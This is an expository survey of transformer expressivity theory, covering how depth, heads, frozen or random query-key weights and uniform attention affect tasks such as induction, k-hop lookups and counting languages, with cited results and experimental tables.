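A second layer does not remove the need for several heads. Yu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 64 vectors to compute the sum of $D$ different pairwise maxima, for $D$ from 2 to 6. With $D$ heads in each layer, the lowest error was around 0.00001 relative to the variation in the target. Removing one head from either layer made the lowest error 100 to 1,000 times larger.

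### What reading one layer misses

Reverse-engineering trained transformers shows the same difference between one layer and two. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-layer attention-only model as a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram rule predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram rule also uses one earlier token, so an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". These rules can be read from the weights. Multiplying a head's QK weights by the token embeddings gives a table of which tokens attend to which, and a similar product with the OV weights gives the effect of attending to a token on the next-token prediction.

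A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of the odd phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current word affects only how strongly the head attends to the earlier word, not which next words the earlier word makes more likely.

But one-layer models can compute functions that a table of skip-trigrams cannot. In such a table, every earlier token adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible next token, whatever else is in the text. With two bits and a fixed query token, the total is an affine function of the bits, so the table cannot compute XOR. As an earlier section showed, two softmax heads in one layer can, because each head's attention weights must sum to one, which makes the weight on one token depend on the others.

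For example, suppose a head gives "keep" a score of 5 and copies useful information from it. If the text also contains a token with a score of 15 and a value of zero, that token gets more than 99.99% of the attention split between the two. The skip-trigram is still in the table, but it has almost no effect. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that attention depends on all the visible tokens. To read the table correctly, one therefore needs to know which tokens tend to occur together.

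With two layers, the tables can fail to show the mechanism at all. In the induction construction above, the second-layer head compares its query only with the copied tokens, so a table built from the token embeddings would give every pair of tokens a score of zero, even though the head finds its match almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output:

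- In K-composition, the output becomes part of the key, as in induction.
- In Q-composition, it becomes part of the query, as when the 3 from $g$ selects an entry of $f$.
- In V-composition, it becomes part of the value. If both heads attend to the previous position, the pair moves information two positions forward.

A head in the second layer can read a first-layer head's output through its queries, keys or values. Reading it through queries or keys changes where the second head attends. Reading it through values combines the two heads into what "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls a virtual attention head, which has its own attention pattern. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair could form a virtual head.

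In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, only K-composition seemed to matter. It linked one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, to several induction heads. Most of the other heads still behaved roughly like skip-trigrams. A software bug caused an error in the published diagram of the links between heads, and the page now has a correction, so the exact strengths deserve some caution. In a separate test that does not depend on the diagram, the induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a table of common word combinations could not predict.

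Measuring only the direct effect of first-layer heads on the output can also understate their importance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model that reached 99.99% accuracy on its task. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while leaving the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. The first layer still matters because the induction heads depend on what it writes into their keys. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads did help the output directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

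## What further layers add

Two layers can compose two functions. In some longer chains of lookups, each further lookup needs one more layer. Other chains need far fewer layers, because a transformer processes all positions in parallel and can compute parts of the chain in advance.

### Following a chain by doubling

The $k$-hop induction task repeats the induction lookup $k$ times. Each hop starts at the token that the previous hop found and searches only to its left. In the string c d b c a b a, the first hop starts at the final a, finds the earlier a and returns b, the token after it. The second hop finds the earlier b and returns c, and the third finds the earlier c and returns d.

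Three layers are enough for all three hops. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it. In the second, every position makes one hop, so the final a retrieves b and the c at position 4 retrieves d. In the third, the last position attends to position 4, because the token before it is b, and copies the d retrieved there. If the last position made only one hop in each of the second and third layers, it would reach only c.

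If every position already holds the result of $r$ hops, one more layer extends the reach to $2r + 1$, because the next hop lands on a position that holds the result of $r$ further hops. The reach grows as 1, 3, 7, 15. This agrees with a theorem in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, which gives a causally masked construction for $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, one head per layer and constant width. The construction needs four layers for seven hops and eight for 100. Trained models show a similar threshold, described in a later section.

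Whether fewer layers could be enough is less certain. The paper proves that the depth must grow in proportion to $\log k$, but the proof assumes the conjecture about telling one cycle from two. Massively Parallel Computation can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a very shallow transformer that followed long chains of hops could be used to solve the cycle problem faster than the conjecture allows. The bound also requires $k$ to grow like a power of the input length, so it doesn't apply to a fixed number of hops, such as 16, as the text gets longer.

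Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, studied how many steps a transformer can make with this kind of parallel work. Their prompts list the links of a chain in any order, such as 2 3, 1 2, 3 4, and end with a starting token. They assume that a token can read its partner in the pair, and that a position can read any earlier position with which it shares a value. Under these rules, the maximum number of steps for $L$ layers is between $2^{L-1} - 1$ and $(3^{L-1} - 1)/2$, which gives 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 15 to 40 for five.

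The gap comes from the order of the links. A position that holds the link 3 4 can sometimes pick up 2 3 and 4 5 in the same layer, which triples its stretch of the chain instead of doubling it. Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer model that reached the predicted maximum. But that maximum follows from the assumed rules, and a transformer that moved information differently could exceed it. The analysis also assumes vectors wide enough to hold everything a position collects.

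### A chain that blocks doubling

Doubling works when the model can follow part of the chain at an earlier position, before the last position needs the result. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, constructed a task that prevents this. For example, a prompt might list which country each city belonged to in each year, then where each person was born, and end with "Kafka 1920". The answer is Czechoslovakia, because Kafka was born in Prague. The model cannot look up the country at the row "Kafka, Prague", because the year comes later in the prompt and the causal mask hides it.

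The general task has $L$ functions, a starting value $i_0$ and a final query $w$ made up of several parts. The model must compute

$$i_1 = f_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

from a prompt that lists the tables in reverse order, from $f_L$ to $f_1$, followed by $i_0$ and $w$. An $(L+1)$-layer model with one head per layer can do this. Its first layer copies $i_0$ to the last token, and each later layer makes one lookup. For the Kafka question, the last token holds the name after one layer, Prague after two and the country after three.

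Each lookup head uses binary addresses. An entry with address 101 has the key 101 010, the address followed by its complement. A query for 101 scores 3 against this key, and a query for 100 scores 2. Multiplying the scores by $\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the prompt length, makes the softmax pick the right entry almost exactly. The width therefore only has to grow like a power of $\log n$.

With $L$ layers, the model must be much larger. Chen and colleagues prove that it fails whenever

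$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension and $p$ the precision in bits. For any fixed $L$, the size must therefore grow like a power of $n$. The proof needs no conjecture and allows arbitrary functions in the feed-forward blocks.

However, the exponent is tiny, at 1/256 for two layers. With 12 heads of dimension 64 at 16-bit precision, $Hdp$ is 12,288, so the theorem applies only to prompts longer than about $10^{1047}$ tokens. It establishes a difference in growth rates but can't be used to predict the behavior of any model that someone could build.

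### The communication game

The proof replaces the transformer with a game that Chen and colleagues call the autoregressive communication model. Each player holds one part of the prompt: a table, the starting value or the final query. The game has one round per layer. In each round, every player shows everything they have collected to the players who hold earlier parts of the prompt, and each of those players sends back a reply. A reply can have at most $2Hdp$ bits for each token that the receiving player holds. The player who receives the replies keeps them, but the players who sent them forget what they were shown. After $L$ rounds, the player with the final query must give the answer.

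These rules mirror masked attention. A later token's query reaches all earlier positions, and each head returns a weighted sum of their value vectors and the total weight, as in Alice's message in the one-layer induction proof. The forgetting corresponds to the causal mask, which prevents information from flowing from later tokens to earlier positions.

The tables at the start of the prompt are far longer than those near the end, and the player who must answer holds a single token, so that player receives few bits in each round. In each round, the proof keeps a large set of possible tables that produce the same messages to the players with later parts. If those players cannot yet tell which version of $f_1$ is in the prompt, they send the holder of $f_2$ the same questions in the next round for every version, so the holder cannot tailor its replies to the entry that matters. After $L$ rounds,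 at least two versions of the last table remain that require different answers but have produced the same messages.

### Why the mask matters to the proof

The circuit complexity barrier mentioned earlier makes it hard to prove limits on bidirectional transformers. Chen and colleagues make this precise for symmetric circuits, in which each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. A bidirectional transformer with $6D$ layers can simulate any such circuit of depth $D$ with $s$ wires, using $Hdp$ of order $(s/n)^2$. A proof that some task needs $Hdp \ge n^{\varepsilon}$ in an 18-layer bidirectional transformer would therefore show that depth-3 symmetric circuits need about $n^{1+\varepsilon/2}$ wires for it. Complexity theorists have not proved a comparable bound even for such circuits with a number of wires proportional to $n$.

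Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that random restriction, the technique Hahn used to prove limits on hard attention, does not work on symmetric functions. For example, a parity gate with some inputs fixed still computes the parity of the others, or its opposite.

In the simulation, many positions act as gates, each reading bits from anywhere in the input. A causal mask prevents this because most positions can see only part of the input. A limit on masked models therefore has no such consequence for circuits, and the proof can use the fact that players in the game forget information.

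The mask also makes the task harder. A bidirectional model can copy the year to every position in its first layer. Doubling then works again, so the model solves the task in at most $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers. The bound for $L$ layers is therefore not evidence that a bidirectional model needs one layer per lookup.

Similar limits hold for other designs. State-space models such as Mamba read the input one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li et al., 2026) considers a chain of functions, each given as a table of $N$ entries, in the order the model must apply them. An $L$-layer model whose state holds $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each can apply $L + 3$ functions only if $d^2p$ is at least of order $N/L^3$. With $L + 4$ layers, a state of one number with about $\log N$ bits is enough. The lower bound is numerically much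 stronger than the one for transformers. For a million entries and four layers, it requires $d^2p$ to be at least about 15,600, up to an unspecified constant factor.

How hard such chains are to compute depends on the kind of machine. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, describe Chen and colleagues' task as an iterated index function, where the result of one lookup becomes the address of the next. They build a harder variant that quantum circuits of depth about $\log\log n$, followed by a single AND gate, can compute. A masked transformer with constant depth needs $Hdp$ to grow as a power of $n$ to compute the same variant.

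### Writing the steps down

A one-layer masked transformer can solve the composition task if it generates intermediate tokens (chain of thought). After "Kafka 1920", the model can write "Prague", and on the next pass that token helps form the query for the table of countries. Chen and colleagues use one head for each lookup, so the layer has $L + 1$ heads and its size stays within a power of $\log n$. Each written token feeds the last layer's output back to the first, which gives the model another sequential step. Their $L$-layer limit therefore applies only to models that must answer in a single pass.

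If a model writes $t$ tokens, one with about $t$ times as many layers can always do the same computation in a single pass. Replacing layers with tokens can take many tokens, though. For 100 hops of induction, eight layers are enough, while a one-layer model must either write 100 intermediate tokens or be large, by the result in an earlier section. The size requirement is weak, since $Hdp$ (with $d$ now the embedding width) needs only to be of order $N/k^6$ for $k$ hops and an input of $N$ tokens. At ten hops, that is $N$ divided by a million.

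The timing of intermediate tokens matters for state-space models. Zubić and colleagues find that their lower bound still holds if the model writes all of these tokens after reading the whole input, because it can't reread the tables. If the model writes one token after each input token, a single layer can follow a chain of any length. A transformer can reread its input at every pass, so it can write all its intermediate tokens after the input.

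### Programs made of counts

The lookups above need heads that find one particular position. Researchers have also studied what depth adds when a model only counts. C-RASP is a small programming language for studying this, a variant of RASP, a 2021 language for describing transformer computations. At each position, a C-RASP program can test which token is there, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the answers with "and", "or" and "not". A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another.

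Checking balanced brackets takes depth 2. The program marks every position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, then counts the marks. A string is balanced if it has no marks and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string `())(` has two of each, but its first three characters include one opening and two closing brackets, so the program marks the third position and rejects the string.

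A transformer can run this program with one layer for each level of nesting. In the first layer, a head with equal attention weights compares opening with closing brackets, as in the majority example, and the feed-forward block writes a mark wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A head in the second layer checks for marks. A start token, which contributes the same value everywhere, lets a head compare a count with a constant. Equal weights are enough for counting, but they are bad at retrieving a single token (see the next section).

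Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that C-RASP programs of depth $k$ recognise the same languages as $k$-layer masked transformers of fixed precision, except that the transformers need a start token. Their transformers have no positional encodings and round every number except the sums inside attention.

These transformers cannot do more than count because, with a fixed number of bits, the vector at a position has only finitely many possible values. A head's output therefore depends only on how many earlier positions hold each value. Extra heads and width let a layer use more counts at once, but they don't nest one count inside another, so the theorem's limits on depth hold however many heads each layer has.

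### Strings with exactly $k$ blocks

The languages that separate one depth from the next are simple. $L_k$ contains the strings with exactly $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. ($L_k$ is unrelated to the number of layers, $L$.) For example, aabbba is in $L_3$. A string is in $L_3$ if it contains an a followed later by a b and then another a, but no b followed later by an a and then another b. Each letter in a pattern adds a nested count, so the program has depth 3.

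Yang and colleagues prove that $k$ layers can recognise $L_k$ and that $k - 1$ layers cannot. A 96-layer model of this kind, as deep as GPT-3, therefore could not correctly decide at every string length whether a string has exactly 97 blocks.

The proof represents a string as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for each a and a step up for each b. A comparison of counts, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A program contains finitely many such comparisons, so the grid has a large rectangle that no line crosses. The proof fixes the beginning of the string to lead into this rectangle and the end to lead out of it. In the free middle part, every innermost comparison has a constant answer, so replacing these comparisons with constants removes one level of depth from the program.

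Repeating this step leaves a program of depth 1, whose output cannot depend on the order of the letters in the middle. For $L_3$, suppose the fixed beginning is aab and the fixed end is a. Putting ba in the middle gives aabbaa, which has three blocks, while ab gives aababa, which has five. Both middles contain one a and one b, so the program gives the same answer for both strings and must be wrong about one of them.

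Yang and colleagues then trained transformers without positional encodings on 800 strings for each language. The models had to predict, at every position, which tokens could come next. This is easier than recognising the language because the models see only the beginnings of valid strings. The theory predicts that $k - 2$ layers are enough for $L_k$. In $L_3$, for instance, the last block has started once the current token is a and a b has already occurred. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

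| Language | Layers the theory requires | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the required layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_3$ | 1 | – | 100% |
| $L_4$ | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| $L_5$ | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| $L_6$ | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| $L_8$ | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| $L_{10}$ | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| $L_{12}$ | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The prediction is very accurate at small depths and less precise at larger ones. The theorem rules out perfect accuracy over all lengths, but a shallower model can still be right on many strings of a few hundred tokens, so the 75% and 77% are consistent with it. The ten-layer model reached 62% on $L_{12}$ because training failed to find the weights for perfect accuracy that exist at that depth. Yang and colleagues suggest that width, the variety of the data and the training dynamics of deeper models may play a role.

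They also prove a hierarchy for models with common positional encodings, using a different family of languages. They did not test it, because they expect the failures to appear only on extremely long inputs. Language models use positional encodings, so the sharp thresholds in the table should not be expected of them.

### One set of weights or many

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, construct transformers for grammars that build sentences from phrases within phrases, up to a fixed number of levels. The number of layers grows linearly with the number of levels. The paper does not show that this depth is necessary. The grammars generate finitely many sentences, which a large enough network could memorise, and the paper has no proof that a shallower network of similar size would fail.

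The table compares the assumptions of these results, including the depth hierarchy that Yang, Angluin and Chiang proved in 2024 for unique hard attention.

| Result | Model | Claim about depth | Needs a conjecture? | One set of weights for all lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Angluin and Chiang | masked, unique hard attention | more layers recognise more languages | no | yes |
| Yang and colleagues | masked softmax, fixed precision except in sums | $L_k$ takes exactly $k$ layers | no | yes |
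| Chen and colleagues | masked softmax, about $\log n$ bits | $L$ lookups: small with $L+1$ layers, large with $L$ | no | no |
| *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* | masked softmax, about $\log n$ bits | $k$ hops take about $\log k$ layers | for the lower bound | no |
| Tian and colleagues | assumed rules for moving information | $2^{L-1}-1$ to $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps in $L$ layers | no | no |
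| Zubić and colleagues | state-space model | $L+3$ functions: small with $L+4$ layers, large with $L$ | no | no |
| Nandakumar and colleagues | attention that depends only on position | layers proportional to grammar depth are enough | no | finite languages only |

The last column matters most for length generalization, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Chen and colleagues' $(L+1)$-layer construction needs wider vectors as the prompt grows, so the network for 1,000 tokens is different from the one for 10,000. The $k$-hop construction keeps its width constant, but the paper allows a different function at every position, so the computation at position 5,000 need not be related to the one at position 50. These results show that a good network exists at each length, but they are no reason to expect that weights trained on short inputs will work on long ones.

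The impossibility half of Chen and colleagues' result does apply to fixed weights, but only at lengths no prompt will ever reach.

If a transformer of the kind that Yang and colleagues study has fewer than $k$ layers, it must misclassify some string for $L_k$, even if it is perfect on every string up to the longest one in training. With $k$ layers, some fixed set of weights is correct at every length. The theorem does not give the length at which the shallower model first fails, or show that training finds the general solution in the deeper one. Experiments have to settle both questions, and the evidence here is encouraging. The models were trained on strings of 201 to 250 tokens, and in most cases those with enough layers were still perfect on strings of up to 400.

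## Results that hold query and key weights fixed

"Fixed query and key weights" can describe three different models, and a result about one may be false for another. If the query and key weights are frozen at random values, attention still depends on the input. If the attention pattern itself is fixed, every input gets the same attention weights. Uniform attention is the fixed pattern in which all the attention weights are equal.

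Suppose a head's random QK weights happen to give a 1 twice as much weight as a 0 before normalisation. From the last position, the three kinds of head attend to two short strings as follows:

| Model | Attention on 1 0 1 | Attention on 0 0 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random QK weights | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Fixed pattern (an arbitrary one) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Uniform attention | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

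### Random weights and many heads

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, studied one layer of $M$ heads with frozen random QK weights. The input is a query vector $x_0$ and $N$ other vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Leaving out a constant entry that the paper adds to each vector, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big\langle v_m,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_0^\top W_m x_i\big)\, x_i \Big\rangle$$

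Here $W_m$ is a random matrix that stands for the product of head $m$'s query and key weights, and $v_m$ is the head's value vector, the only part that training changes. The expression after the comma contains no trained numbers, so it is a fixed list of features for each training example. Training with a squared-error loss is then linear regression on those features, which has no bad local minima. The experiments used 1,000 heads and 16-dimensional vectors, so the regression had 17,000 unknowns. Training $W_m$ too would change the features along with the coefficients, and the problem would no longer be linear.

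With enough heads, this layer can approximate any average of the form $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i F(x_0, x_i)$, where $F$ is a function with a convergent power series whose coefficients shrink fast enough. One example is the average of $(x_0 \cdot x_i)^4$ over the list. For $d$-number vectors, $n$ training examples and $M$ heads, the error bound has one term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and another that shrinks like $d/\sqrt{M}$, so the number of heads stops limiting the bound only when $M$ is around $d^2 n$. At $d = 16$ and $n = 4{,}096$, that is about a million heads, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer heads were useful in practice. A layer with 1,000 heads clearly beat a plain random-feature network with the same number of trained parameters at learning averages of polynomials.

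Adding heads does not let this layer compute anything beyond such averages. Two softmax heads can compute XOR, but this layer cannot, because for a fixed query its output is a sum of one term per position, as in a table of skip-trigrams. Replacing softmax with ReLU therefore matters for XOR, although Fu and colleagues wrote that the replacement, which they made for convenience, "does not change the essence of the attention mechanism". They leave softmax, positional encodings and deeper models as open questions.

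In the language model BERT-base, the products of trained query and key weights look more like the identity matrix than like random noise around zero. Centring the random matrices on the identity improved the bounds for functions of the similarity $x_0 \cdot x_i$. In the experiments, this centring helped on one such function but hurt on averages that do not involve the query.

Researchers often justify studying frozen weights by arguing that in very wide networks the weights barely move during training, so the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) measured the distance between networks and that linear model at widths from 16 to 4,096. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, widening an ordinary two-layer network reduced the distance from 246.2 to 56.9, but widening a network with linear attention increased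 it from 3.7 to 12.6. The attention network was still the closer of the two.

### One frozen layer as a universal approximator

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, kept the softmax and the feed-forward block. They proved that one layer with frozen random query and key weights can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, as long as each output depends only on the tokens up to its position and the inputs are bounded.

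The proof again treats each head as a random feature. It starts from Yun and colleagues' universality theorem, in which the weights can be chosen freely. It then applies a general result that a trained combination of enough random features can replace well-chosen ones. Here, the trained value weights combine the heads. The theorem does not specify how many heads are enough.

The printed proof has a gap, because it claims that the heads are enough without the feed-forward block. Under a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so every head there returns the first token's vector unchanged. The value weights can form only linear functions of that vector, so no number of heads could square a number stored in it. The theorem itself includes a feed-forward block, which makes it plausible. If the vectors encode positions, enough random heads give each position enough different averages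 to determine all the tokens before it, and a large block can compute the answer from them. Most of the computation then happens in the block, as in the one-head constructions from an earlier section.

The one-layer limits still apply when the query and key weights are frozen, because Sanford and colleagues' bound for induction holds for every choice of those weights.

### Training with frozen weights

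Dong and colleagues also trained three kinds of full transformer. In the standard model, they trained all the weights. In Frozen-QK, they trained everything except the query and key weights. In MixiT, they replaced each head's attention pattern with a random matrix that is the same for every input, and trained the rest.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-hop induction, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
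| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Ten-digit addition, accuracy | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, accuracy | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Wikitext, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The retrieval task lists up to 30 key–value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must return that key's value. The induction task used 100-token sequences, up to 16 hops and five-layer models. It used only 100 test sequences, so the second decimal place of its results means little.

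Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive on language modelling, which is fair for Fineweb-edu but generous for Wikitext. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are. If the reported scores use natural logarithms, the Wikitext perplexities are about 16 for the standard model, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. Freezing the QK weights raised perplexity by about a third on Wikitext and about an eighth on Fineweb-edu. It also reduced how much a model could memorise. In a test with arbitrary key–value pairs, the standard model stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter and Frozen-QK stored 2.25.

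### How frozen weights can find a match

The trained Frozen-QK model solved retrieval with the two-layer induction mechanism described in an earlier section. This is possible because attention scores depend on both the QK weights and the vectors they multiply, and training can still change the vectors.

Suppose a second-layer head has two-number queries, (1, 0) for the token a and (0, 1) for b, and its frozen key matrix is

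$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For induction, the key at each position has to match the query of the token just before it. The first layer's value and output weights are trainable, so they can write (0.4, −0.8) at every position that follows an a, and (0.8, 0.4) at every position that follows a b. The frozen matrix turns these vectors into the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). A match then scores 1 and a mismatch 0, and scaling up the written vectors widens the difference. A random key matrix almost always allows this because its output has no more dimensions than its input, so some input produces any key the head needs. The trained token embeddings play the same role for the first layer.

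Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze even more. They trained only the input embeddings and the output matrix that turns final vectors into predictions, leaving all attention and feed-forward weights random. Two-layer models of width 1,024 still reached 100% on retrieval, with an attention pattern like that of an induction head. Training only the input embeddings also gave 100%, while training only the output matrix gave 17.7%. Frozen weights can therefore do the matching if training can adjust their inputs, but the model must be wide enough. At width 16, training both the embeddings and the output matrix gave 1.3% on modular addition, compared with 97.2% when all weights were trained.

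In a deep transformer, trained earlier layers can change a later layer's keys and queries even if that layer's own QK weights are fixed. A one-layer analysis leaves this out, so a proof that one layer with fixed QK weights cannot do something is weak evidence about a deep model with fixed QK weights, and even weaker evidence about a deep model that trains all its weights.

### Patterns that ignore the input

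MixiT has no such mechanism, because the outputs of earlier layers cannot change its attention patterns. Its 11% accuracy on retrieval is no better than guessing. The number of pairs varied randomly from 1 to 30, so a model that ignored the final key and returned a random listed value would be right about 13% of the time.

MixiT can add two numbers because both always have ten digits, so matching digits are always the same distance apart. An attention pattern that depends only on position can pair them, and the feed-forward blocks can do the arithmetic. Success on such tasks gives no evidence that a model can look things up by content. More heads can help because each has its own random pattern. On balanced brackets, MixiT's accuracy rose from about 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256, at the same total width.

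Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT cannot be a universal approximator. When the attention weights are constants, a head's output is a weighted sum of the input vectors and so is linear in the input, while functions such as the induction lookup are not. This argument applies to attention but not to the feed-forward block that follows it. If one head outputs $0.6a + 0.4b$ and another $0.3a + 0.7b$, the block can recover $a$ and $b$ and then compute any function of them. Fixed attention weights therefore do not prevent universal approximation at a fixed input length, given enough heads, width and hidden units. The problem is how large the model has to be, which universality theorems do not address.

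Language models with fixed attention patterns performed badly in *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025). The paper trained variants with about 500 million parameters each on up to 15 billion tokens.

| Attention in the model | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Same pattern for every input, derived from one fixed text | 79.1 | 1.4% |
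| Queries and keys computed from the token embeddings alone | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| Fixed-text patterns and standard attention in alternate layers | 38.5 | 20.3% |
| None | 993.5 | 0% |

In the third-row model, attention patterns depended on the input but not on earlier layers' outputs. Its QK weights were trained, but every layer computed its queries and keys from the original token embeddings. The model therefore could not build the usual induction head, whose keys include information copied by an earlier layer, and it did hardly better than the model with one pattern for every text. Frozen-QK kept its QK weights random but applied them to the earlier layers' outputs, and its perplexity rose by a third instead of doubling. The two studies used different data and model sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the inputs to the QK weights matter more than whether the weights are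 trained.

These differences can be hard to see on some tests. On seven multiple-choice tasks, the fixed-text model averaged 50.0% and the standard model 51.9%, where guessing gives 39.9%. The model with alternating layers nearly matched the standard one, so a limit proved for fixed patterns in every layer does not necessarily apply to a model with a few ordinary layers.

### Uniform attention and the cost of a lookup

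Uniform attention appeals to theorists because softmax and average-hard attention agree when all the scores are equal, so a construction made of uniform layers works under either definition. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) calls models with uniform attention a promising approximation to softmax transformers. C-RASP's counting programs also compile into these models.

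Altabaa and colleagues proved that for lookups the approximation can be exponentially expensive. In their task, the input lists all $2^m$ keys of $m$ bits, each with a value of +1 or −1, and ends with one of the keys as a query. The model must output that key's value. One softmax head solves this with vectors of $m + 2$ numbers, but a causally masked model with $D$ uniform-attention layers and $p$-bit numbers needs a width of at least

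$$\frac{2^m}{D(p + m)}$$

The softmax construction writes each key as a list of +1s and −1s and uses dot products as scores, scaled so that each bit where a key differs from the query divides that key's weight by $3m$. With $m = 2$ there are four keys. Before normalisation, the matching key gets weight 1, the two keys with one wrong bit get 1/6 each, and the key with two wrong bits gets 1/36. The query token also gets weight 1 because it matches itself, but its value is 0. Even if all three wrong keys have the opposite value, the head outputs $(1 - 1/3 - 1/36)/2.36$, or about 0.27, times the correct value, so the sign is correct. The margin stays above 1/4 for every $m$.

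The lower bound follows from a counting argument. Under a causal mask, nothing at the listed keys can depend on the query, which comes later. A uniform head at the query position sums the value vectors from the list in the same way for every query. Across all layers, the query position therefore receives a fixed set of at most $D$ times the width sums, each of which can take at most $2^{p+m}$ values. There are $2^{2^m}$ possible lists of values. If two lists produced the same sums, the model would give the same answer for both, even to a query for a key on which they differ. The sums must therefore distinguish every list, which gives the bound.

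This does not contradict the theorem by Yang and colleagues in the previous section that C-RASP programs match fixed-precision softmax transformers layer for layer. Their simulation preserves depth but not width, because it uses separate counts for every possible query vector. Even vectors of four 8-bit numbers have about four billion possible values.

The bound depends on the mask and on the query coming last. Without the mask, two layers with uniform attention and small width are enough. In the first layer, every position averages over the whole input. If certain coordinates are nonzero only for the query token, they then hold a scaled copy of the query at every position. Each position's feed-forward block compares this copy with the position's own key and keeps its value only if they match. The second layer adds up the remaining values.

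Small trained models showed the predicted contrast. Softmax models reached 100% accuracy in every run, from 4 keys to 64. Uniform models with four layers and width 256 solved the task with 4 keys but fell to about 55% with 64, where chance is 50%. The theorem does not explain that failure, because at 16-bit precision it rules out a model of that size only from 32,768 keys upwards. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the lookup may also be hard for uniform models to learn, which is the likelier explanation at 64 keys.

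### More data and larger models

The amount of training data can decide whether a fixed pattern describes a trained head well. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses one layer that trains a single matrix as both query and key weights, with the value weights fixed at the identity. The target function mixes tokens partly by position and partly by content. When there are few training examples relative to the embedding dimension, the weights with the lowest training loss attend by position, much like a fixed pattern. Above a threshold, weights that attend by content have the lowest loss. The attention layer outperforms a linear model whose pattern ignores the input only above this threshold. The analysis assumes random Gaussian tokens and a very large embedding dimension, and it does not show that gradient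 descent reaches the lowest-loss weights.

A result from a small frozen model can also fail to hold in a deeper one. When Dong and colleagues trained the random transformers of Zhong and Andreas on ten-digit addition, accuracy was 100% with 2 layers but 23.5% with 8. They attribute the drop to token vectors becoming more alike from layer to layer, which makes tokens harder for the last layers to distinguish. MixiT, whose random matrices they scaled to prevent this, still had 100% accuracy with 16 layers.

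The largest Frozen-QK language models in the study had 12 layers and read 256 tokens at a time. Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell faster than the standard model's as the list of pairs grew, so the gap might widen with longer inputs, but the experiments did not include inputs as long as those current language models handle.

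## Which functions transformers favour

Even when training can change every weight, many functions usually fit the data equally well, as parity and OR did on the four labelled strings in the opening section. Theorists have proposed that a transformer might favour functions that depend on few tokens, functions whose output rarely changes when a single token changes, or functions that ignore token order. These three proposals come from different models of a transformer, and they conflict on some very simple functions.

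### Few relevant tokens

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* that if a transformer's weights have limited size, the number of training examples it needs before its error on new inputs matches its training error grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The theorem covers softmax attention with any number of heads and layers and a slightly modified layer normalisation.

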